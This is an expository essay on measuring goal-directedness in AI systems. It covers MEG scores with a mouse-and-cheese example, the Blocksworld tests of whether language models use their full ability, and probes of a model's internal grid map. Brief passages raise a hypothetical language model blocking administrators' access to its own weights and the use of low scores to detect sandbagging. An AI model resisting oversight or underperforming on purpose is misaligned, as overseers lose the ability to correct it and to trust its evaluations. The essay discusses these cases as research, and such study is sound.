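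The survey also describes researcher Vanessa Kosoy's *goal-directed intelligence*, a definition that does tie goals to success. Roughly, a system scores highly if every program that does at least as well at the system's goal is much longer than a description of that goal and the system's starting assumptions. Kosoy proved that, of two systems with the same goal, the one with the higher score does better at it, so AlphaGo, the weaker player, could never score above AlphaZero. The score is useful for judging how formidable a system is, but it cannot show whether a weaker system is trying just as hard, because it measures the goal and the skill together.

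### Reading a goal from a failed plan

Eighteen-month-old infants will help an adult whose plan they have just watched fail, so they must be able to tell what the adult was trying to do. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) set out to give machines the same ability. Their model separates how well an agent searches for a plan from how long it searches. An agent may search well but give up early, or search badly but keep going until it finds a plan. Zhi-Xuan also made this distinction in a reply to Shimi's essay.

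In the model, the agent explores possible future states one at a time. It may stop searching after any state, and in the standard setting it explores about 38 on average. If it stops before finding the goal, it carries out a partial plan towards a promising state and plans again from there. The quality of the search depends partly on how well the agent estimates its remaining distance from the goal and partly on noise. The chance that the agent explores state *s* next is proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ), where f(s) is the estimated length in steps of a plan through *s* and γ is the noise. At γ = 0.1, the agent is about 22,000 times as likely to explore a state as one whose plan looks one step longer, compared with only about seven times at γ = 0.5.

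To infer a goal, the algorithm simulates many such planners with different goals and gives more weight to those whose moves match the real agent's. In one test, an agent in a maze was trying to get one of three gems, which lay behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. To get the blue gem, it needed to collect two keys from the bottom of the maze. Instead it used its first key on a door that brought it closer to the gem, and could no longer reach it. The algorithm ruled out the red gem when the agent walked past the door leading to it, and settled on the blue gem when the agent used its key on the wrong door. Earlier plan-recognition methods assumed that agents could always reach their goals, so they could not have interpreted this failure.

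The attempts included both perfect and flawed plans. Three quarters of the way through, the algorithm's first choice of goal was right 74% of the time in the maze, where a guess would be right a third of the time, and 87% of the time in a simulated computer intrusion with twenty possible goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also varied the skill of the agents. In a game of spelling words with blocks, the algorithm's accuracy was 87% for agents with a good estimate of their distance from the goal, but 43% for agents that only counted how many parts of the goal were already in place. In the maze, accuracy fell from 73% to 53% when agents were much more likely to give up. The experimenters had given every agent a goal, but the worse the agents planned, the less their behaviour revealed about it, as the evidence view predicts.

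The experiments have two limits. The algorithm assumed that every agent had a goal from a fixed list, so the experiments did not test whether it could recognise an agent with no goal. It also assumed fixed values for effort and quality, which are separate in the model, instead of estimating them from behaviour. The experiments therefore don't show whether an agent that gives up after a few states has little computing power or doesn't care very much.

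### A model for every level of competence

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how far a system has a goal at all, starting from Dennett's intentional stance. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

If they predicted that a system would always act perfectly, only perfect systems would score well. So they build a whole set of model policies. They express the goal as a payoff, and for every average payoff that some policy could earn, from the worst to the best, they take the policy that earns exactly that much and is otherwise as random as possible. *Entropy* is the measure of this randomness. Choosing the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the system except its level of success. The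 score is then

MEG = max over *m* of E[ Σ ( log *m*(action | what the system observes) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

where *m* is a model policy from the set, the sum runs over the system's decisions, *n* is the number of actions available at each decision, and E is the average over what the system really does. A model gains when it gave a high probability to the action the system took. The subtracted term is what a random guess would have earned, and the maximum picks out the model whose level of competence fits best.

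Their example is a mouse in the middle of a grid, with cheese on its left or right with equal probability. The mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, so the mouse earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. Each model policy is a mouse that goes towards the cheese with a fixed probability *m*. Using natural logarithms, its score is 0.8 log *m* + 0.2 log(1 − *m*) − log ½.

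If *m* = 1, the model gives no chance to the one run in five in which the mouse turns away, and its score is minus infinity. With *m* = 0.9 the score is about 0.15. The best choice is *m* = 0.8, where the first two terms are −0.18 and −0.32. They add up to −0.50, and subtracting log ½, which is −0.69, leaves 0.19. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best model has *m* = 1, its predictions are never wrong, and the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. The same formula gives the scores of other mice:

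| Probability of going towards the cheese | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

Any mouse that does better than chance gets a positive score, so weak agents count. But the score still depends heavily on success, since a mouse that succeeds four times in five gets only 28% of the perfect mouse's score. MacDermott and colleagues also saw this when they tested policies in a small grid with a cliff. The score fell from 2.4 when a tenth of the moves were random to 0.20 when half were.

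The left side of the table shows that a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always runs to it. MacDermott and colleagues intended this, because they want to measure how likely a result is to have come about by accident. They note that one could give a negative score to any system that does worse than random. Either way, an evaluator should not treat every failure as a lack of ability. For example, a chess program that reliably loses faster than a random player must be choosing its moves by their effect on the result.

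Raw scores also grow with the number of decisions. If the 0.8 mouse makes ten separate runs, its total is 1.93, above the 0.69 of a perfect mouse that makes one. Ten runs give more evidence of a goal than one, but they don't show that the less reliable mouse wants cheese more.

### A poor nose or a weak appetite

Now suppose that one mouse always wants the cheese but has a poor sense of smell, so it turns the wrong way one time in five. A second mouse has a perfect sense of smell but wants the cheese in only 60% of runs. In the other 40% it wanders at random, which takes it towards the cheese half the time, so overall it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The formula uses only how often a mouse turns towards the cheese, so both mice score 0.19. The measure detects a goal in a weak agent, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that falls short through weakness from one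 that falls short through indifference.

An evaluator can sometimes tell the two mice apart by changing what goes into the model. In another of MacDermott and colleagues' examples, the smell that reaches the mouse is a separate variable from the cheese's location. If we model the mouse with the poor nose this way, it always goes where the smell points, which is the best it can do with the information it has. By their theorem on the limits of the score, it gets the full 0.69. The half-interested mouse smells the cheese correctly but ignores it in some runs, so it stays at 0.19. To build this model, though, the evaluator has to find out how good each mouse's nose is, and the runs to the cheese alone do not show that.

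This works for systems with poor senses but not for systems that plan badly. The weak chess program in the first section sees the whole board but can't look far ahead. The model policies cover every level of competence, but they assume that agents err at random and make serious errors less often than minor ones. The chess program walks into the same deep trap every time, however much it loses by doing so. A model of random error predicts this behavior badly, so the program's score understates how much it pursues winning. A model that looked two half-moves ahead would easily predict the same blunders.

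Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared these two ways of modelling mistakes. Eight people judged agents' goals in ten mazes, six of which involved flawed or failed plans. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with those of the algorithm that simulates limited planning and 0.51 with those of an older method that assumes random error. This was a small pilot study, and it measured agreement with people rather than accuracy. When the researchers gave the older method advance information about which states the agents would visit, it identified the right goal at least as often as the newer algorithm by the late stages. It was worse at explaining mistakes such as turning back for a forgotten key, which it treated as random error.

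### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard argue that behavioural measures confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. Suppose an agent's goal is to reach cheese in a grid, but the grid contains no cheese. No route is better than any other, so wandering at random is as good a strategy as any. They conclude that the behavioural definition makes every agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

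MacDermott and colleagues, however, prove that a system scores zero for any goal its decisions cannot affect. All policies then earn the same average payoff, and the set of models contains only the most random policy with that payoff. That policy guesses at random, so it does no better than the guessing it is compared with. The proof also covers the goals that troubled Shimi, because if every state satisfies a goal, every policy earns the same payoff. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that if zero is the highest score available, all behaviours are still *equally* goal-directed towards the missing cheese. That is true, but a system that scores zero does not have the goal by this measure.

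The case shows the opposite weakness, which is that a system can have a goal and still score zero. A hungry mouse that searches every corner of an empty grid also scores zero, although it plainly wants food. The same is true of Scheffler's cat, which crouches at a hole from which no mouse comes. MacDermott and colleagues treat their score as a measure of the evidence that a set of observations provides, so a low score does not show that a goal is absent. An observer could get better evidence about the mouse by putting cheese in the grid and watching again.

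Rajcic and Søgaard next replace the mouse with a stone. A stone cannot move, so its random behaviour and its best behaviour are the same. They accept that the theorem may already cover this case. The arithmetic supports this, since a stone has only one available "action" and its highest possible score is therefore log 1, which is zero.

Rajcic and Søgaard's last variation replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. The score is again zero, because every policy earns the same payoff. They suggest that the theorem may not apply, since the mouse's choices lead to different states of equal worth, but the proof requires only equal payoffs. The score could rise above zero if the payoff also depended on something the mouse controls, such as how long it stays out of the hole. The mouse would then have something to aim for, and a positive score would be correct.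 Rajcic and Søgaard call problems of this kind technical and easy to address, and they mention the method of Everitt and colleagues, which estimates capability separately, as a possible solution.

### How finely to describe a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about description is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it might settle for claiming the cheese now and eating it later. We can always add another detail to the description of a goal, and they see no general way to decide which version the system has. This matters in their AI example, a language model that blocks administrators' access to its own weights. A technician can safely pause the model in some other way if it wants only to keep that access closed, but not if it wants to avoid every interruption.

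An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows that a measure can score a wrong goal higher than the true one. They took policies that were optimal for reaching a goal region in the grid with the cliff, and widened the region from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies do well at an easier goal, so success is weaker evidence that a policy has that goal. They then used an algorithm to search for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, and with the four-square region it found one that scored 35.4. The policy always headed for the nearest squares of the region, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its moves better than the true goal did.

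In some cases, we can't tell which goal a system has by watching it in a single setting, however long we watch. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, it will appear at least as directed towards the step as towards the outcome. If the mouse can relieve its hunger only by eating the cheese, it will look at least as keen on the cheese as on being full.

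The best available reply is to change the setting. An experimenter can offer the mouse bread as well as cheese, feed it before the run, or block the nearest squares of the goal region and see whether the policy heads for the others. The evaluator does not need to distinguish between two descriptions that predict the same behaviour in every setting the evaluator cares about. However, the score of MacDermott and colleagues applies only to the conditions in which it was measured, and they leave extending it to altered conditions for later work. Rajcic and Søgaard would add that the evaluator still chooses which settings and descriptions to compare. That is true, but once the evaluator has chosen, which description predicts better depends on the mouse's behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to accept such measures as practical tools if researchers state the assumptions behind them.

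Behaviour is even harder to interpret when other agents are involved. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for a piece of cheese, where one mouse sees its rival walk away from the cheese. The rival may be bluffing, or it may be bad at following a scent. If each mouse reasons about what the other will do, the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that models of this kind can go far beyond toy examples. The watching mouse could judge better if it had already seen how well its rival follows a scent when there is nobody to deceive.

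## How can a test hold capability fixed and measure the pursuit of a goal?

Everitt and colleagues measure a language model's ability separately from its pursuit of a goal. They test each skill that a task requires on its own, predict how well the model would do the whole task if it used those skills fully, and compare that prediction with its actual performance. The resulting score measures the model's success relative to what it could have achieved, unlike maximum entropy goal-directedness, which rises with success.

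### A score relative to ability

Everitt and colleagues define a model's goal-directedness on a task as

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_full − R_random)

Each R is an average *return*, where the return is the total reward earned on the task, such as the height of a tower in centimetres. R_actual is what the model earns. R_random is what a policy that picks every action at random would earn. R_full is the most that any policy could earn with the model's level of the relevant capabilities.

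Suppose, with invented figures, that two models each have to build the tallest tower they can from two of three blocks. Towers built at random average 15.0 cm. The first model can measure blocks accurately enough to average 16.2 cm, but its towers average 15.6 cm, so its score is 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. The second model measures badly and could average only 15.6 cm, which it does, so its score is 0.6/0.6, or 1. Their towers are equally tall on average, but the second model scores higher because it did as well as its ability allowed.

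A model that performs at chance scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score. A score above 1 means the evaluator has underestimated the model's capability.

The score is less reliable for a model with very little capability. If a third model could reach only 15.1 cm by making full use of its skills, a change of half a millimetre in its average tower height would move its score by 0.5. The formula puts weak and strong systems on the same scale, but an evaluator needs many more runs to score a weak one reliably.

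### From separate skills to a prediction

The experiments take place in Blocksworld, a simulated table of blocks that the model moves by typing commands. The model gets three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. One command measures a block's height, with a random error whose standard deviation is 10% of that height. The instructions explain this error and allow any number of readings. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is about 0.8 cm for one reading and 0.2 cm for the average of sixteen.

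There are four main tasks, each of which breaks down into skills that Everitt and colleagues test separately.

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and stack two of them into the tallest possible tower | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers so that the shorter is as tall as possible | Listing arrangements, calculating their heights, choosing the best |
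| Plan and Execute | Solve the same problem, then build the towers | The three above, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same without being given the heights | All five |

In Plan and Execute, each command has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one and a 20% chance of returning an irrelevant Wikipedia passage along with the usual reply.

To predict a model's return in Information Gathering, the researchers first ask it only to estimate the height of one block, and they record its errors. A simulation then takes the blocks from the full task and adds a randomly chosen error from that record to each block's true height. It stacks the two blocks that are tallest by these noisy estimates and records the tower's true height. The predicted return, R_full, is the average of that true height over 10,000 simulations.

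For example, suppose the blocks are really 9.0, 8.0 and 7.6 cm tall, and the simulation draws errors of −0.2, −0.3 and +0.4 cm. The estimates are then 8.8, 7.7 and 8.0 cm, so the simulation stacks the first and third blocks, which reach 16.6 cm. The tallest pair would reach 17.0 cm, and a random pair would average 16.4 cm.

The other predictions combine several kinds of error. In Cognitive Effort, five blocks can be divided into two towers in fifteen ways. The simulation generates only as many of these divisions as the model managed to list, adds the model's typical calculation errors, and picks the division that looks best. It then moves as many blocks to the wrong tower as the model tended to misplace when choosing. For Plan and Execute, the simulation also adds the model's building errors, and for the Combined task it adds measuring errors as well.

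In an online comment headed *GDM paper* (GDM is Google DeepMind), a commenter asks how anyone can calculate a score for Information Gathering, which has only one subtask. The calculation uses a simulation that assumes a model, once it has its estimates, will pick the two blocks with the largest estimates and stack them without error. A model that makes a mistake at either step loses marks for goal-directedness. Such mistakes are probably rare in such a simple task, but in a more complicated one the score would depend heavily on whether the evaluator had thought to test every skill.

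### What eight models did with their skills

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 random seeds for each task and subtask. They left out runs that a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about a hundred, and excluded a model from any task it did not understand.

Most models underused their abilities on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using theirs fully. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involve measuring, though the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

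The models most often fell short in measuring. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and started building anyway. Its towers were worse than they could have been. But in a run of the Information Gathering task, the same model measured each of four blocks once, remeasured the two that looked tallest until it had four readings of each, and built the best possible tower.

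Success and score differed most clearly in Plan and Execute. No model did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high because they built about as well in the full task as they had when they only had to build. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built nearly flawlessly when the researchers gave them the arrangement. When they first had to find the arrangement themselves, they did no better than the other models, so they scored lower.

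The models came in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Two further tests gave a similar order, with some exceptions among the Gemini models. One counted how many readings a model took when its only task was to estimate height. In the other, a tower of fifteen blocks fell while the model was partway through building it, and the model could either give up or start again. Everitt and colleagues conclude that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. The stable order suggests that the models differ in some general property, but that property could be skill at managing long tasks.

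Repetition is not always a sign of persistence. The weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop and kept measuring the same block, so the researchers compared medians instead of means on the measuring test.

### Encouragement

If a model isn't using all of its ability, urging it to try harder should improve its performance. Everitt and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Information Gathering task. Telling the model to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model's return stayed well below what its measuring skill predicted.

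Later experiments by Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), reported in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, cover more models. They put short statements before a wide range of tasks given to five models, most of them as old as those in the block experiments. Statements that the task was meaningless, or too hard to be worth the effort, reliably lowered the quality of the work. Encouraging statements had mixed effects. Nahum and colleagues suggest that some apparent limits of language models may reflect too little effort rather than too little capability.

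In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found a stronger effect of encouragement in seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. A panel of other language models compared the results without knowing which prompt had produced them. Stressing the importance of doing well improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and the encouraged version won 76.8% of the comparisons that weren't tied. When success would have funded a harmful cause, the work got worse, winning only 40.5% against work done for no stated cause. The models' skills were the same throughout, so performance on an ordinary prompt is a poor guide to the most a model can do.

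It is less clear that encouragement made the models pursue their goal more strongly. Their reports on technical failures were about 66 words longer, but a model may read "this is very important" as a request for fuller, more elaborate writing. In that case, the prompt has changed the goal the model was given, not how strongly the model pursues it. Similarly, a model told there is no point in trying hard may be complying when it writes less.

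### Newer models and harder tasks

All eight models in the block experiments now have successors, so their scores describe the models of early 2025. The tasks may also be too easy for current models. *GDM paper* reports scores above 95% for Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 and above 70% for GPT-4, and points out that a measure so close to its maximum can't show whether a later model is more goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues emphasise that models fell short, while the comment emphasises that the best ones fell only slightly short, but both describe the same results.

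A high score on an easy task is also weaker evidence that a model is pursuing the goal. A model that can solve a problem with a tenth of its ability will score 1 even if it makes little effort. Everitt and colleagues accept that the best evidence comes from tasks that a model can solve only by using its full ability.

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) compares how five models use their actions while exploring an unfamiliar environment. GPT-5 mini used many of its early actions to scan and measure, while Qwen3 did hardly any of either and used up most of its energy early on by interacting with objects. Newer models still differ in how much they find out before they act, but we cannot tell from the action counts alone whether Qwen3 lacked skill or persistence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*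 (2026) notes that consistent failure is ambiguous in the same way, so it examines agents' internal states as well as their behaviour.

### What the separate tests can miss

The method treats performance on a small task as a measure of capability, which is valid only if small tasks need less motivation than large ones. If a model held back equally on both, the prediction would be too low and the model would still score 1. For example, the second model in the worked example might be excellent at measuring but never take more than one reading, whatever the task.

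Everitt and colleagues reply that if this were the general pattern, models would appear fully goal-directed, and most did not. This rules out models generally slackening as much on the capability tests as on the full task, but they may still have slackened somewhat on the tests. The paper's own results suggest that some did, because the models that took the fewest readings when measuring was their only job also tended to have the lowest overall goal-directedness scores. Taking fewer readings makes estimates worse, so these models probably appeared less capable than they were. Their true goal-directedness scores would then be even lower than reported.

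*GDM paper* suggests that an unexpectedly low score could reveal *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms in a test. That would work if the model held back only on the large task. If it held back to the same degree on the small ones, it would look less capable than it is but fully committed to the goal.

The score also measures only pursuit of the given goal. A model trained to keep its answers short and finish promptly might stop after one reading because it is pursuing that aim. Everitt and colleagues compare this to people and animals, who weigh an explicit goal against background ones such as saving energy. A low score would then correctly describe how the model pursued the goal of building the tower, but it would not show that the model's behaviour had no goal.

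Measuring a model's own goals in a similar way is difficult. Zhou and Ackerman had each model choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as which lives to save or which policies to adopt, and worked out a consistent ranking from its choices. They then had the model write entries for a contest, promising that the best entry would bring about an outcome it had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Entries written for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of comparisons, no better than chance. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that such rankings should not count as evidence of goals that motivate a model elsewhere, though they did not test the most advanced models.

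Finally, the model has to understand how the small tasks fit together. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that models nearly always had the right approach, such as measuring before choosing an arrangement. But in three of the four tasks, the researchers had to add a hint that the first arrangement the model thought of might not be the best. A model that needs this hint can already list and compare arrangements, so it may lack either persistence or the skill of knowing when to use its abilities.

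### Is combining skills itself a capability?

Suppose a model can measure accurately and build accurately, but loses track when it has to do both. Separate tests of the two skills would then overestimate what it could achieve. In the worked example, if trouble combining its skills limits the first model to 15.6 cm, the correct value of R_full is 15.6 rather than 16.2, and the model's score rises from 0.5 to 1. The formula still works, because it refers to all the relevant capabilities, but the evaluator has left out the ability to combine skills and mistaken the model's lack of it for weak pursuit of the goal.

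Language models do have this trouble. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) describes the *compositionality gap*, which Press and colleagues documented in 2022. It is the proportion of cases in which a model gets each of two steps right but gets the combination wrong. A model might know who wrote a book and when that person was born, but give the wrong year when asked for the birth year of the book's author. *AgentCoMa* (2025) tested models on problems that combine a commonsense step with an arithmetic step. Models usually solved both steps separately, but the average gap was 29%, and it was just as large for models specially trained in reasoning.

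Lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation for failures on such short questions. It is even less likely in *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), which tested small language models on pairs of skills they had mastered separately. When a model had to apply both skills in a single call (one request and one response), its average accuracy on a set of digit problems was between 0.9% and 6.4%. When it applied them one after the other in two calls, accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%. The same models could usually combine a new skill with an operation they had seen in training, as we would expect if models learn to combine skills.

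Everitt and colleagues have a partial answer. They led the Gemini models through the Information Gathering and Combined tasks one step at a time, within a single conversation, asking for the height of each block in turn and then for the towers. The models usually did better than when they had to organise the same work themselves. The researchers designed this check to test whether long conversations were causing the decline. It shows that they were not the main cause, and that the Gemini models could carry results from one step to the next. But because the researchers decided when each step began and ended, the check doesn't show whether a model that fails to organise its work is unwilling or unable to do so.

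The objection is stronger for some results than for others. Taking another reading only requires repeating a command, and the models did this more often when measuring was their sole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote in one run that it should take more readings, and in another it took them and used them well, so a missing skill is a poor explanation for the times it took only one. A missing skill is a good explanation for the results of GPT-4 and GPT-4o in Plan and Execute, where they had to keep track of an arrangement they had worked out themselves while commands went wrong and irrelevant text appeared. They coped with the same disturbances when they were given the arrangement, so the difficulty may lie in combining planning with building. Everitt and colleagues did not lead these two models through the task step by step.

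### Where to draw the line

Researchers attribute similar behaviour to unwillingness in some cases and to a lack of capability in others. When agents take too few measurements, Everitt and colleagues attribute this to "unwillingness". In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had fifty rounds to learn which of two partners did better work. They settled on one within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and never reconsidered. The paper describes these agents as lacking a capability to explore.

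Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, give the best evidence for a missing skill. They had five advanced models choose batches of experiments on proteins, catalysts and other materials. The models' written reasoning mentioned exploring in 92% of cases, but their choices stayed close to candidates they had already tested. How strongly a model wrote about exploring did not correlate with how unusual its choices were. When the researchers removed the earlier results from the prompt, the models explored again. The researchers conclude that the models were trying to explore and doing it badly. They relied on another language model's reading of the written reasoning to judge what the models intended, so that judgement could be wrong. The study gives a reason not to assume that failures on difficult tasks show reluctance,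 but it does little to explain the missing measurements in Blocksworld, because measuring a block again is much easier than finding an informative experiment among thousands.

*CaRT* (2025) treats deciding when one has enough information as something a model can learn, for example when it asks a patient questions before making a diagnosis. But training can make a model more persistent as well as more skilful, so an improvement after training could come from either.

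*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) goes further and lists keeping to a goal among a model's capabilities. On this account, an agent that forgets its main task while dealing with a minor obstacle has a gap in its abilities. That is a reasonable description for an engineer who wants a more useful agent, but an evaluator who used it to calculate the score would count every shortfall as a missing capability. R_full would then always equal what the model had achieved, so every model that did better than chance would score 1.

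To avoid this, the evaluator needs a reason to call something a capability other than that it would explain the shortfall. One approach is to vary the help a model gets. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) isolates a model's ability to carry out a long task by supplying both the plan and the facts it needs. An evaluator could run the Combined task in a similar way, giving some runs a detailed plan for when to measure, compare and build, and others only encouragement. If the plan helps and encouragement doesn't, the model probably lacked the skill to organise its work. If encouragement alone improves the result, the model already had that skill. The plan should not say how many readings to take, because the test is meant to observe how the model decides that.

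The answer will often be mixed. In the worked example, suppose encouragement raises the first model's average from 15.6 to 15.8 cm and a plan raises it to 16.0. Of the 0.6 cm it lost, lack of effort seems to account for 0.2 cm and poor organisation for up to 0.4 cm, since some of the plan's benefit may come from making the model more persistent. *STaD* (2026), which studies how models fail on tasks such as scheduling meetings, recommends reporting accuracy on separate skills alongside the points where models fail to combine them. With both kinds of result, an evaluator would not have to attribute the whole 0.6 cm to a lack of effort.

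## Can internal states show whether a failure came from a missing goal or a mistaken picture of the world?

A system can be skilled and trying to succeed, yet fail because it is wrong about its situation. Suppose someone tells an agent on a grid to walk to a marked square, and the agent steps away from it. The agent may not be trying to reach the square, or it may be wrong about where the square is. To tell which, some researchers look in the system's internal states for its picture of the world and check whether the step would make sense if that picture were accurate.

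### Why watching may not be enough

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can learn by watching an agent. They assume that the agent has a *world model*, a set of beliefs about what causes what, and that it always takes the decision that best serves its goal according to this model. They also assume that the model correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the setting where the observer watched the agent. Even then, the observer often can't determine from past behaviour what the agent will do in a new setting.

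In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Of the patients on record, 60% do well on B and 40% on A. The AI then has to treat people who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on every frequency in the original records. Under one model, 80% of the new patients would do well on B and 20% on A, while under the other, 40% would do well on B and 80% on A. It's impossible to tell from the records which model is right, because hidden differences between patients affect both blood pressure and recovery. The records don't show what happens when a drug changes blood pressure but not those differences.

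If the first model is true but the AI has the second, it will give the new patients A, although B is four times as likely to help them. An observer would see an AI that had always treated patients well suddenly start choosing badly. The observer would see the same thing if the AI had been pursuing something other than health all along, such as low costs, and the two aims now required different treatments for the first time.

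The original behaviour gives a little information about which treatment the AI would prefer for new patients. Bellot and colleagues show that the share of new patients the AI expects to do well on B, minus the share it expects to do well on A, must lie between −40 and +80 percentage points. The observer therefore can't rule out a preference for either treatment. This range also assumes that the AI's goal is the health outcome in the records. If the AI instead pursues its own version of health, which agrees with a good recorded outcome at least 90% of the time, the guaranteed range widens to −64 to +82 points. If the observer doesn't know how the AI's version of health relates to the recorded outcome, the range is −100 to +100, so past behaviour shows nothing about the AI's preference.

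Behaviour also doesn't show how much harm an agent believes it is doing. Bellot and colleagues derive bounds under which an AI that gives the original patients B could believe that this harms nobody, or could believe that 40% of them would have been better off on A.

Watching the agent in more settings narrows the range of possible decisions, especially if someone has experimented with the conditions that are about to change. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision. These limits apply to observers who see only behaviour. They are a reason to look inside a system, though an observer may not find the answer there.

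### A language model on a grid

Researchers usually examine a network's internal states with a *probe*. This is a small classifier that predicts some piece of information from the network's *activations*, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. Researchers train the probe on cases where they know the right answer, then test it on new ones.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues used both probes and behavioural tests to study GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI. The model was told to reach a goal on a grid in as few steps as possible. At each turn it saw the whole grid as text and chose a step up, down, left or right. The grids were 7 to 15 cells a side and ranged from open floors to mazes. The researchers had also tried hiding the parts of the grid that the agent had not yet seen,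 but even the more powerful GPT-5.1-Thinking then retraced its steps needlessly and walked towards known dead ends, which made it hard to distinguish limited skill from a missing goal.

With the whole grid visible, GPT-OSS-20B made more mistakes as the task got harder. The share of its steps that lay on a shortest route fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in mazes. The researchers then rotated the grids, reflected them, or swapped the start and the goal, which doesn't change the length of the shortest route. They found no significant difference in performance across 300 pairs of grids. A model that only tended to move in one direction would probably have done worse on some of the altered grids, so this is some evidence that the goal's position guided GPT-OSS-20B's steps.

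In another test, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps were towards the key. When a grid had two equally short routes and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

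Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. The model may also have had a mistaken picture of the world. The instructions still explained how keys open doors, so it may sometimes have acted as if there were a door to open. Either explanation would produce the same detour to the key.

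### The map inside the model

To find out what picture of the grid the model had, the researchers trained a probe on activations from the end of the prompt, just before the model began its written reasoning. The probe used these activations and a cell's coordinates to predict whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. It was right for about 70% to 75% of cells. A simpler probe, which could only compute a weighted sum of the activations, was right for 39.1% on 11-by-11 grids, so extracting the map takes more computation than a weighted sum.

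The decoded maps were blurred. The probe often put the goal in several neighbouring cells at once, and it missed many walls. But its best guess for the position of the agent or the goal was less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids.

The researchers then worked out the best steps on each decoded map and compared them with the model's steps. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map. For example, if the goal is three cells to the agent's right but the decoded map shows it directly above the agent, a step up is wrong in the grid but right on the map. If the map reflects the model's picture of the grid, that step was a sensible attempt to reach the goal. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate or fuzzy pictures of the grid, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, can explain a substantial fraction of the failures.

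That conclusion is reasonable, but the 57.9% figure supports it less strongly than it seems to, because some wrong steps will match an inaccurate map by luck. In the example, three of the four possible steps are wrong in the real grid, and one of those three is right on the map, so a model that picked among the wrong steps at random would match the map a third of the time. We should therefore compare 57.9% with a chance rate of perhaps a third, not with zero. Luck may also help explain why the figure was 88.4% in grids with few walls but 37.4% in mazes, since two directions are often equally good when there are few walls, while a maze usually has only one good direction. The model made most of its mistakes in the mazes, where the map explained the smallest share of them.

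The map also predicted the model's steps less well than the real grid did. On average, 86.9% of steps were right in the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded map. If the map were exactly what the model was acting on, its steps should fit the map at least as well as the grid. The researchers also report how often a step that was wrong on the map was right in the real grid. This was 86.6% on the smallest grids and 61.1% on the largest. Combining these figures gives the share of all steps that were right in one but not the other:

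| Grid size | Right only in the real grid | Right only on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | about 8.6% | about 1.3% |
| 15 × 15 | about 13.1% | about 12.8% |

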